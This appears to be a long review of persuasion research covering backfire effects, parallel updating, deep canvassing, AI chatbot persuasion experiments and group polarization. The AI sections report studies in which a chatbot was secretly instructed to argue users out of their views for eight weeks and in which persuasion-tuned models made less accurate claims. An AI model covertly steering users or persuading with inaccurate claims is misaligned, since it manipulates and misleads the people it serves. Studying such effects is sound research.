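These figures are the students' own estimates of how much their opinions had changed. Each student had to compare their current opinion with their memory of an earlier one, soon after writing about the merits of the study. Someone who has just spent ten minutes attacking the other side's research may well feel surer and report a change, even if they would answer a question about the death penalty exactly as they did before. Asking that question twice and comparing the answers is a better way to measure change.

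Whether a study finds polarization seems to depend on how it measures it. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization when they asked people how their views had changed. But Guess and Coppock (2018) report in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* that no replication had found it by comparing people's answers before and after they saw the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that some people, but not many, move from a moderate view to a more extreme one after reading mixed evidence.

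The experiment also had no control group. All 48 students read one study on each side, so nobody could tell what they would have thought after reading something else.

### The same experiment with comparison groups

Guess and Coppock ran the experiment again with 686 people recruited online (a figure from a later *Errata*). They first asked for people's views on seven-point scales, then randomly assigned each person to read one of six pairs of studies. Each study found that the death penalty reduces crime, found that it increases crime, or was inconclusive.

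Among the 118 people who read one study on each side, the original method reproduced the 1979 result. Supporters reported becoming more favourable to the death penalty and opponents less so, and these reported changes were larger than the original ones. But in both camps, people randomly assigned to read two studies finding deterrence were about a point more confident that the death penalty reduces crime than people assigned to read two studies finding the opposite. Support for the death penalty also moved in the direction of the evidence in both camps, but by less.

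Evidence against people's views changed their beliefs at least as much as evidence that supported those views did. Among supporters, replacing an inconclusive study with one against deterrence lowered belief in deterrence by 0.36 points, while replacing it with one in favour raised belief by 0.12. Among opponents, a study in favour raised belief by 0.31 points and a study against lowered it by 0.20. This may be partly because people near one end of a scale have more room to move towards the other. Even so, people can apparently be influenced by a study they think is poor.

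Guess and Coppock ran two other experiments, one on gun control and one on the minimum wage. Across all three, 23 of the 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, though only 11 were clearly distinguishable from zero. The gun control experiment surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans soon after a mass shooting in Orlando. Most of its effects were negligible. The clearest effect came from evidence against gun control, which reduced support for stricter laws by 7 or 8 percentage points among people who had favoured them.

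Guess and Coppock acknowledge that an average effect in the expected direction doesn't prove that nobody moved the opposite way. In the minimum wage experiment, one group watched a video on each side of the debate, and their views ended up more spread out than those of people who had watched neutral videos (a standard deviation of 2.09 points against 1.64). Some of them may have moved away from the position a video supported. But the spread would also grow if everybody moved in the expected direction and some moved much further than others.

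### The backfire effect

The term "backfire effect" comes from research on correcting false beliefs. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave students mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim. Some of the articles included a correction. In two of the five studies, the correction strengthened the false belief among the people most inclined to hold it (Nyhan, 2021, *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*).

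The best-known case concerned the Bush administration's claims about Iraqi weapons. Nyhan quotes figures from an early draft of the paper in *Corrections research in Washington Post*. Among conservatives who saw only the claims, 34% thought Iraq had hidden or destroyed its weapons before the American invasion. Among those who also saw a refutation, 64% thought Iraq had possessed the weapons.

The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the effect on a much larger scale, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues. They concluded that none of their corrections triggered it. In an early version with 36 issues, reported by the journalism institute Poynter (2016), only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and the effect went away when they used simpler wording. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), liberals moved significantly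 towards the facts on 85% of the issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%.

Some apparent backfires may be noise. In *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) linked backfires to unreliable measures of belief, meaning questions that the same person answers differently on different days. If researchers test enough corrections with such questions, a few will seem to backfire by chance.

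Nyhan now considers backfire extremely rare. In his view, corrections usually make people's beliefs somewhat more accurate, but false beliefs survive partly because many people never see the correction. Before the 2016 American election, only 3% of people who read an untrustworthy website's article that fact-checkers had examined also read the fact-check. The effects of corrections also fade, especially when politicians keep repeating the false claim. After Barack Obama released a birth certificate in April 2011 showing that he was born in Hawaii, more Americans believed that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the number had fallen back to its earlier level.

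### Moving in parallel

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) argues that backfire is uncommon and that persuasive information normally produces parallel updating, in which opposed groups shift in the same direction by similar amounts. Its evidence is a large set of randomized survey experiments, some new and some reanalysed or repeated from earlier research.

In one of these, Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby had a randomly chosen group read a 1,000-word opinion article from the *Wall Street Journal*, in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for replacing the American tax code with a flat tax of 14.5%. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their support for a flat tax from 1 to 7, and rated it again ten days later. The participants were 860 people from an online work platform and 518 policy professionals, such as political staff, journalists and lawyers. The table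 shows how much higher support was among people who read the article than in the control group.

| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants, straight away | 1.13 | 0.54 |
| Online participants, ten days later | about 0.90 | about 0.31 |
| Policy professionals, straight away | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Policy professionals, ten days later | less than half as large | less than half as large |

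Republicans and Democrats both moved towards supporting a flat tax, which is evidence against backfire, but calling their shifts "parallel" overstates the similarity. Among the online participants, Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats, and the difference is probably too large to be chance. Republicans already favoured a flat tax more, so the article widened the gap between the parties by about 0.6 points, and the gap was still that much wider ten days later. Among the professionals, the estimates were too imprecise to show whether the parties responded differently, and the Democrats' shift could have been chance.

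Coppock considers such differences mild, and notes that equal changes in underlying opinion can appear as unequal changes on a survey scale. Equal steps in log-odds looked unequal as credences in the previous section for the same reason. Whether two groups moved in parallel therefore depends partly on the choice of scale, but whether they moved in opposite directions does not. This makes the evidence that backfire is rare stronger than the evidence that everyone moves equally.

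In Coppock's experiments, the immediate effect of an article, video or summary of research was typically about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. A third to a half of that effect remained after ten days. Only one of the studies followed people for 30 days, and it found no further decline after day ten.

### What the critics accept and what they dispute

In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), five political scientists discussed Coppock's finished book without Coppock taking part. They raised few objections to the claim that backfire is rare, but had more doubts about what follows from it. Coppock had already addressed several of their points in drafts of the book.

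Diana Mutz asked how people who move in parallel could reach a consensus. If both sides hear the same evidence and move equally on a scale, the gap between them on that scale stays the same. But they could get closer if one side had heard less of the evidence before and was now catching up. They could also drift apart if each side heard mostly arguments for its own view, even if no argument backfired. Andrew Little suggested that this might explain why political opinion so often diverges outside experiments.

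Another objection is that the effects are small. Coppock answers that they should be, since people would otherwise change their minds with every advertisement they saw. This makes small effects plausible, but a campaign may still find them too small to be worth the money.

The critics worried more about what Coppock counts as information. His claim excludes group cues, which are messages about who supports what. For example, telling Americans that congressional Republicans back a bill usually makes Republican voters like it more and Democratic voters like it less. John Sides and Eunji Kim pointed out that most political messages contain such cues, so a theory that excludes them may leave out much of politics.

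Coppock (2019), in an earlier draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, illustrates the distinction with an imaginary Thanksgiving dinner. A progressive listens to her uncle's tirade in favour of a wall on the Mexican border. Her support for the wall drops from 2 to 1 out of 100, because she now associates it even more with bigotry. Her support for other border security rises from 20 to 25, because some of his points were informative. Her liking for him falls from 90 to 8. Coppock thinks people often mistake this last kind of change for a failure to persuade.

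The example also shows how the distinction could make the theory impossible to refute, since its defenders can always blame a drop in support on a group cue. Coppock's experiments are a fair test because the researchers chose the messages before they knew the results. Elsewhere, people meet messages that mix information with group cues, and it is harder to say in advance which of them should count as information. Even Paul's article identified its author as a Republican, though Coppock argues that most of its effect came from the arguments.

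Survey experiments also may not tell us much about ordinary life, because they make people look at messages they might otherwise skip. Sides noted that field experiments probably produce smaller effects, and that Democrats and Republicans have moved apart on many issues. Coppock's 2019 draft has examples of the parties moving in the same direction and of them moving apart. Between 2001 and 2017, support for same-sex marriage rose in all 19 demographic groups that the Pew Research Center tracked, by 2.1 percentage points a year among Democrats and 1.2 among Republicans. On abortion, the parties had similar views in the 1970s and then diverged. But these polls interview different people each year, so some of the divergence may come from people choosing a party that suits their view of abortion.

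Finally, parallel movement tells us little about how people reason. Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found that people argued against contrary arguments, accepted agreeable ones uncritically and ended up with more extreme attitudes. They saw this as motivated reasoning, or reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. Coppock thinks that randomized comparisons refute the claim that attitudes become more extreme. Little replied that motivated reasoning may only weaken the effect of unwelcome evidence, in which case the absence of backfire doesn't count against it.

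Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, points out that researchers often infer motivated reasoning when a message fails, although the message may just have been unconvincing. To tell which, they would have to measure people's motives or change them experimentally. Coppock's experiments do neither, a limit Coppock acknowledges in the 2019 draft: "I know whether, but I don't know how."

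### A belief and the attitude built on it

Correcting a belief may not change the attitude that seems to depend on it. Druckman describes a simple model in which an attitude is a weighted sum:

$$\text{attitude} = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here *v* is how good or bad a person thinks something is in one respect, *w* is how much that respect matters to them, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose someone gives a carbon tax's effect on emissions a weight of 0.2 and divides the rest between fairness and cost. If a study raises their rating of that effect by one point, their attitude to the tax should rise by 0.2 points.

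In Guess and Coppock's death penalty experiment, people who read two studies for deterrence believed in it about one point more than people who read two against it, whether they supported or opposed the death penalty. Support for the death penalty differed between the two reading groups by 0.68 points among supporters, but only 0.23 among opponents. One explanation is that supporters rely heavily on deterrence, while opponents object mainly for other reasons, such as the risk of executing an innocent person. The experiment didn't measure those other reasons. But opponents had plenty of room to become more favourable, since their support averaged less than 2 on the seven-point scale, and the studies that found deterrence barely changed it.

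People can also accept a fact but interpret it to fit their existing views. Nyhan cites research in which partisans learned the same facts about a problem, then assigned blame in line with their politics. The evidence is mixed on how often a change in people's beliefs changes their attitudes. A persuader could save a lot of effort by first asking, "If this turned out to be true, would you support the policy?"

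### What to expect from one good piece of evidence

In a typical audience, a good article or study might move three to five people in every hundred from opposing a policy to supporting it. Ten days later, one or two of them might still support it. People's beliefs about the specific fact presented will often change more than their views on the policy. The gap between the two sides will probably stay much the same, unless one side hadn't heard the evidence before.

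An effect this small is nearly impossible to see in one listener. A listener's showing no sign of changing their mind is weak evidence that the argument failed, and anger isn't good evidence that it backfired. These figures may not apply to conversations, because a human or AI partner can respond to the listener's own objections and an article can't. Because effects fade and opponents keep talking, Nyhan recommends working through people the audience already trusts, such as Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman who became a climate activist.

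A case may be an exception, most obviously when the audience will learn mainly which group holds the view. It may also be one when they distrust the source so much that they take its reassurance as a warning, like the person who distrusted the pesticide company. Evidence may also have little effect on people who have already heard a great deal about the issue, which is one possible reason why gun control attitudes barely moved after the Orlando shooting.

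Corrections may also backfire when the aim is to get reluctant people to do something. Guess and Coppock cite two studies in which correcting a false belief about vaccines made people who were already averse to vaccination less willing to vaccinate. These studies are probably the best reason not to treat backfire as a myth.

People who disagree sometimes move closer together when the evidence is very hard to avoid or deny. Democrats and Republicans usually disagree about how the economy is doing, for instance, but Nyhan notes that their views converge when the economy is unusually strong or weak.

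## Persuading one person in conversation

A ten-minute conversation can change someone's views for months, and conversations tend to persuade more than written messages do. But the average change is small when volunteers knock on strangers' doors. The largest effects come from experiments that pay participants, and such conversations seem to be rare in ordinary life.

### On the doorstep

Most campaign conversations achieve very little. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) analysed 40 existing field experiments and ran nine more with a canvassing organisation. In both sets, contacting voters had, on average, no effect on which candidate they chose. Contact many months before an election often did persuade people, but the effect wore off before they voted. Campaigns did better in primaries and in votes on single issues, where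 people can't just follow their party.

Deep canvassing is a longer and more personal kind of conversation. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, describe how it worked in a campaign about unauthorized immigrants:

1. The canvasser asks where the person stands on a policy and what they see as the considerations on each side. Canvassers show interest in the answers and don't criticise them, even when they are hostile.
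2. The two exchange stories. The canvasser talks about an immigrant they know, or about their own life if they are one. They ask the person to recall a time when they badly needed compassion and somebody showed it.
3. The canvasser asks what the person makes of these stories, in the hope that they will draw a more favourable conclusion and say it aloud.
4. The canvasser corrects common misconceptions, explains why they support the policy, and asks whether the conversation has changed the person's mind.

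The first famous evidence that conversations like this can change minds was unreliable. In 2014, the journal *Science* published a study in which a short conversation seemed to have a lasting effect on people's opinions about gay marriage. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) recounts how David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found problems when they tried to repeat the study. The journal retracted it after its first author admitted to falsifying some details.

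Broockman and Kalla then ran their own trial, reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). In Miami, 56 canvassers spoke to 501 voters, either about transgender people or, in the control group, about recycling. The voters also answered a series of online surveys that had no visible link to the canvassing. The conversations about transgender people made voters' feelings towards them about 10 points warmer on a 100-point scale, and the improvement was still there three months later. For comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

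In the first two surveys, the conversations made no difference to support for a local law against discrimination. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the control group didn't know the word "transgender", so they added a definition. Support was then 0.36 points higher among the canvassed voters than in the control group, on a scale from −3 to 3. Watching an attack advertisement lowered support in both groups, but it remained higher among the canvassed voters.

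### Which part of the conversation works

The Miami conversations included stories, a video, basic information and a lot of sympathetic attention, and any of these might have produced the effect. Kalla and Broockman's 2019 paper reports three further trials that varied what the conversations included. The table gives their effects in standard deviations, averaged over all the follow-up surveys. Some people shut the door or hung up before giving their opinion on the policy, so the last column gives the estimated effect for those who did give it.

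| Trial | Stories | Effect on everyone who answered | Effect on those who began talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, transgender people | personal and on video | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Immigrants, full conversation | personal | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Immigrants, arguments only | none | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Transgender people, second trial | personal and on video | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, second trial | on video only | 0.08 | 0.10 |
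| Transgender people, by phone | personal | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The most useful comparison is between the two immigration conversations, one with the stories and one without. Canvassers with no experience of this work visited voters in Tennessee and California shortly before the 2018 elections, when immigration was constantly in the news. The conversation with the stories reduced prejudice and increased support for policies that help unauthorized immigrants, and its effect on policy views was about as large after three to six months as after one. The version without the stories had no detectable effect. Comparing the two is a fairer test of deep canvassing than comparing it with election campaigns, which try to change people's choice of candidate.

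The full conversation also averaged 11 minutes, compared with 5 for the shorter one, so the extra time may have helped. Kalla and Broockman reply that longer conversations were no more effective in their second trial, and that filling the time with something else would only have added a different complication. The effects are modest. The full conversation raised the share of these policies that people supported by 2.2 percentage points, and the share they supported strongly from 29% to 33%. The people it reached were also unusual, since the researchers had written to 217,600 registered voters to find 7,870 who would answer surveys.

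In later trials, reported in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) found that canvassers could stop asking voters to recall a similar experience without weakening the effect. Hearing about the other group's experiences was enough. Kalla told INDY Week, a North Carolina newspaper, that the canvasser's own story matters most, and that who the canvasser is doesn't matter as long as the story is good.

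Listening may matter less than its advocates believe. In *Listen for a change?*, professional canvassers had ten-minute video conversations about unauthorized immigration with 1,485 people. The researchers randomly varied whether the canvasser told a story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether they listened attentively and without judgement. The story changed people's attitudes for at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser, but the story was just as persuasive without it.

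Deep canvassing doesn't always work. According to INDY Week, Broockman and Kalla found no effect in an experiment on abortion. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) reports that conversations about reducing the use of jail increased support after a week, but that the effects held up poorly both after people heard a counter-message and at six months. In *Pounding the Pavement*, Panagopoulos, Krasno and colleagues (2026) found that canvassing against campaign finance reform may even have increased voters' support for it.

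The persuader may change too. In *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists*, Kalla and Broockman studied three campaigns and argue that talking to opponents can make activists less hostile towards them. Less hostile activists don't necessarily agree more with their opponents, but their next conversation is probably easier.

### Arguing with an AI

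AI chatbots let researchers run thousands of conversations while controlling what one speaker tries to do. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that talking to an AI can durably reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. In a follow-up, Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that these conversations work even when people think the AI is human. A review cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. That is several times the effect of a typical article.

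*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of ordinary political issues. It covered 76,977 people in the UK, 707 issues and 19 AI models, the most advanced of which dated from the first half of 2025. People rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked to a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Some people instead read a 200-word AI-written message.

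For two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, conversation was 41% and 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. The differences were 2.9 and 3.6 points on the agreement scale, which implies that the messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. (A 10-point move doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides.) A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Coppock's articles kept a similar proportion of their effect after only ten days, so the effect of conversation may also fade more slowly, though the two sets of studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

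Most of the persuasion seems to have come from facts. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, and providing a lot of information worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Strategies based on deep canvassing and on appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to information about the listener added less than half a point.

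Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. On that basis, ten or twelve extra claims would account for the whole advantage of a conversation over a written message. Conversations may therefore be more persuasive partly because they contain more claims, and not only because the speaker can respond to objections. Comparing a conversation with a written message containing the same number of claims would help settle this, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't do that.

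The instructions and training that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The researchers and professional fact-checkers found this by examining 466,769 claims with the help of AI. When told to provide information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and few listeners could check that many in nine minutes. A technique that persuades people to give up a false conspiracy theory can evidently also move them towards a conclusion that rests on false claims.

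An AI can do deep canvassing. *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants* reports an experiment on 1,108 American adults in which such a conversation reduced prejudice more than one about smartphones. Prejudice against a group may respond to different things than opinions on the hundreds of policies that Hackenburg and colleagues studied. Human persuaders may also not get the same results as an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than even experts in written exchanges.

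### Eight weeks of unannounced argument

In all of these AI experiments, the researchers made sure that the persuasive conversation took place. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if the topic had to come up naturally. They built a chatbot platform similar to commercial ones and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. They chose universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, as the topic because few Americans have firm views on it and it is easy to bring up when people ask about work or money.

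After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the platform, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally, at most once per relevant session. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. In the final survey, one of those groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

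| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages about basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

All the changes in the table are in the direction the chatbot argued. The effect of the hidden arguments was barely distinguishable from zero, and weekly surveys showed no clear sign that it grew over time.

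One reason is that many people never encountered the arguments. Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, yet after five weeks the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of those it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, the figure had reached 60%, but the chatbot had raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Other political subjects would have offered fewer openings, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%.

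Low exposure can't be the whole explanation. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the entire effect came from those people, it was about 0.07 standard deviations on average (0.034 / 0.51), still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A couple of sentences in a reply about something else may be too little to change anyone's mind.

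The problem seems to have been that people didn't discuss the subject, not that the attempt was hidden. In a separate experiment on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot told either to favour it or to be balanced. The favourable chatbot moved people's views by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

The tenfold gap between the open and hidden arguments probably overstates the difference in lasting persuasion. People answered the survey straight after the open conversation, when it was obvious which view the chatbot was arguing for, whereas some had last heard a hidden argument weeks before. If the effect of the open conversation faded as GPT-4o's did in the British study, it would be about 0.13 to 0.15 after a month, still roughly four times the effect of the hidden arguments.

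The open conversation also brought people's views closer together, because the chatbot argued against whichever view each person held. It moved supporters of basic income 0.42 standard deviations toward the other side and opponents 0.22, so the gap between them should have narrowed by about 0.64. An article that makes the same case to everyone tends to move both groups in the same direction by similar amounts. The narrower gap isn't evidence of whether basic income is a good idea, since the chatbot would have argued either side.

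A conversation's effect on a whole population depends on how many people will have it. If only one person in twenty would agree to the open conversation, a shift of 21 percentage points among them would be a shift of about 1 point overall. The laboratory figure is probably a more useful guide for someone whose colleague has agreed to talk. Someone who drops remarks into other conversations should expect a much smaller effect.

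Participants whose chatbot had the hidden instruction were also slightly more likely to think that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The study might underestimate the effect in other cases, because the instruction was deliberately restrained and the researchers didn't train the models to be more persuasive. A company that was blunter might have more effect, though users would also be more likely to notice.

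### Getting people to act

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could change what people do as well as what they think. In two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, an AI model spent about seven minutes encouraging participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The control group talked to an AI about something non-political.

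The conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. People also gave the organisation more of a bonus payment, but only by 8 pence on average. These are small actions, and the researchers paid people to take part in the survey, so the results don't show that a conversation could persuade someone to change jobs or give up a large sum.

The conversations that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that changed behaviour most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither was distinguishable from zero. With so few conditions, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes and the worst of the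 eight ways to get signatures, with an effect of 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan how they would act had an effect of 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies had an effect of 23.7.

One explanation is that persuasion and mobilisation affect different people. Attitudes changed mostly among those who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. An organiser who counts signatures may therefore think they have won people over when they have mainly prompted existing supporters to act. Similarly, a speaker may have changed some minds even if the audience does nothing new.

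### What precedes a change of mind online

Experiments usually assign the speaker a strategy, but people arguing on the forum ChangeMyView choose their own. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. Freeborn and colleagues studied 3,051 of these debates. They used AI models to sort the replies into ten kinds of strategy, and a statistical model to estimate how each kind was related to receiving a delta.

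Two strategies were associated with success: conceding a point or offering a compromise (coefficient +0.86) and building empathy and rapport (+0.39). Three were associated with failure: logical reasoning and evidence (−0.16), challenging the other person's assumptions or arguments (−0.37), and changing the subject (−0.48). Appeals to credibility and emotion made no clear difference. Because the model allows a strategy's importance to vary between conversations, the coefficients show the direction of each association but are not a simple measure of its size.

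In one debate, the original poster argued that a well-paid but unpleasant job is better than an enjoyable one with lower pay. An unsuccessful reply began with the claim that the poster had not properly accounted for happiness. In a successful reply, the writer agreed that more money would help up to a point, then argued that it matters less once a person is comfortable, and described turning down a better-paid job. Freeborn and colleagues suggest that the concession worked by establishing a shared background belief, so that the poster could accept the argument that followed.

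That may be right, but these data can't show it, because nobody randomly assigned people to concede. Someone who already half agrees with a poster can concede a point more easily and has less persuading to do. A poster who is starting to change their mind may draw friendlier replies. The successful replies may also have been longer, more polite or about easier topics, and Freeborn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule these explanations out. They add that the label for reasoning and evidence may cover replies that mention evidence without using it well.

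The result for evidence also conflicts with the randomized experiments, in which giving more information was the most persuasive strategy. I would trust the experiments on this point. Conceding what is true in the other person's view is still sensible advice and has little downside, but it should be tested in a separate experiment.

### Choosing an approach

The evidence favours saying something persuasive over listening alone. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 527 Americans argued either for their own view or, as devil's advocates, against it, most of them with an AI that took the opposite side. People who defended their own view against the AI moved further towards the view they opposed than the devil's advocates did (by 0.20 standard deviations). Whether the AI was combative or collaborative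 made little difference to them, but devil's advocates responded better to a collaborative partner. Listening is still the obvious way to find out which belief a disagreement rests on, and people think better of someone who listens well.

The choice between facts and stories probably depends on the subject. Facts probably work better when someone disagrees about what a policy would do, provided the persuader checks them first. The evidence for stories is strongest when the obstacle is how someone feels about a group of people. Stories may also help when agreement is out of reach. *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* is about earning an opponent's respect, which people can give without changing their minds. If the listener already agrees and the aim is to get them to act, helping them plan the next step is probably better than giving them more reasons.

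It is harder to say how often to try, because none of these experiments compared one open conversation with several. The eight-week study tested brief remarks, which are a poor substitute for open conversation. Since more than half the effect of a conversation can disappear within a month, it seems reasonable to have one proper conversation and come back a few weeks later with something new to say.

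## Bringing a group to agreement through discussion

After a discussion, people who already leaned the same way usually agree more closely and lean further in that direction. A mixed group may or may not move towards the middle. Someone who can demonstrate the right answer to a question tends to win over the rest of the group, but most political and moral questions don't have answers that can be demonstrated.

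### Why like-minded groups move further out

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, describes the classic experiment, which James Stoner ran for his master's thesis at MIT in the early 1960s. Stoner gave graduate students of industrial management twelve dilemmas about risk. In one, a man with a secure job for life could join a new company with an uncertain future, and the students had to say how likely the company had to be to succeed before he should move. They answered alone, then reached a unanimous decision as a group, then answered alone again, knowing they could differ from the group. Twelve of the 13 groups accepted more risk than their typical member had at first. In the final private answers, 39% of opinions had moved towards risk, 16% had moved towards caution, and the rest hadn't changed.

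Discussion generally moves a group further in the direction it already leaned, and by more if it leaned strongly. Psychologists call this group polarization, a slightly misleading name because the members often end up closer to one another. Psychologists first thought that groups made people bolder, but some dilemmas, such as whether to board a plane with severe stomach pain, reliably made groups more cautious.

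Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, later tested this on political questions. They had 63 people from two cities in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, so the two sides moved further apart. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), the same researchers add that opinions within each side became more alike, even when people gave them anonymously.

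There are two main explanations. The first is that people respond to the arguments they hear, and a like-minded group supplies mostly arguments for one side. Suppose four people lean towards a carbon tax, and each knows two arguments for it and one against, none of which the others know. If the arguments are equally strong, each person starts with one more argument for the tax than against it. After they share them all, each knows eight for and four against, a difference of four. If they had all known the same three arguments from the start, the discussion would have given them no reason to change their views.

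The second explanation is that people compare themselves with others. Someone may like to think of themselves as fairly bold, or as more committed to the environment than most. If they find that the rest of the group is just as bold or committed, they take a more extreme position to keep their place. People also shift when they learn each other's positions without hearing any arguments, though only about half as far, which supports this explanation. Sunstein points out that this isn't conclusive, since other people's positions are also evidence about what is right.

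*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* compared the two explanations by putting equal numbers from each side into the same group. The sides should move apart if people mainly want to stand out as good members of their own side, and closer together if they mainly respond to arguments, because each side now hears arguments it had been missing. In two experiments with 455 undergraduates, the sides moved much closer together. Sunstein describes an experiment of this design in which the effect was largest for obscure facts, such as the population of the United States in 1900, and smallest for familiar controversies, such as the death penalty. This also fits the argument explanation, since most people have already heard the main arguments about the death penalty.

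But arguments don't have to be new to have an effect. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members spoke about an issue and how often they heard others do so. Repeating their own view made people more extreme, especially in groups whose members reused each other's arguments.

Sunstein thinks that people in a polarizing group may be perfectly rational, since it makes sense to respond to the arguments one hears. That seems too generous if they forget how the group came together. If everyone is there because they support a tax, hearing eight arguments for it and four against reflects who is in the group more than the merits of the tax.

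Sometimes one side also has an advantage whichever way the group leans. In experiments with mock juries, Sunstein and colleagues found that discussion raised the damages jurors wanted a company to pay, even when the jurors started with low figures. Law students mostly agreed that it is easier to argue for a higher award than for a lower one.

### When somebody can show that they are right

In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose E alone, or E and 4. The correct answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Whatever is on the back of the 4, it can't break the rule.

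Only 10% to 20% of people solve this kind of puzzle alone. In an experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, which Trouche, Sander and Mercier cite in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, 70% to 80% of participants got it right after discussing it in small groups. In this pattern, which researchers call "truth wins", the group usually adopts the answer of one member who understands the problem, even if everyone else started out wrong.

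Trouche and colleagues checked whether the arguments themselves were responsible. They gave 42 students in Paris three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. Each student then read a printed argument from an earlier participant. When students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, they switched 45% of the time. No student with the right answer switched to a wrong one.

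Confidence can still lead a group to the wrong answer. Trouche and colleagues cite an older study in which pairs of people solved easy maths problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right chose that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. Other research found that people who alone have the right answer often don't speak up if they are unsure of it. In the later experiments by Trouche and colleagues, the member with the right answer nearly always convinced the group, even when that member wasn't the most confident. They had chosen problems where anyone with the right answer could probably explain it, which someone who had only guessed correctly could not do.

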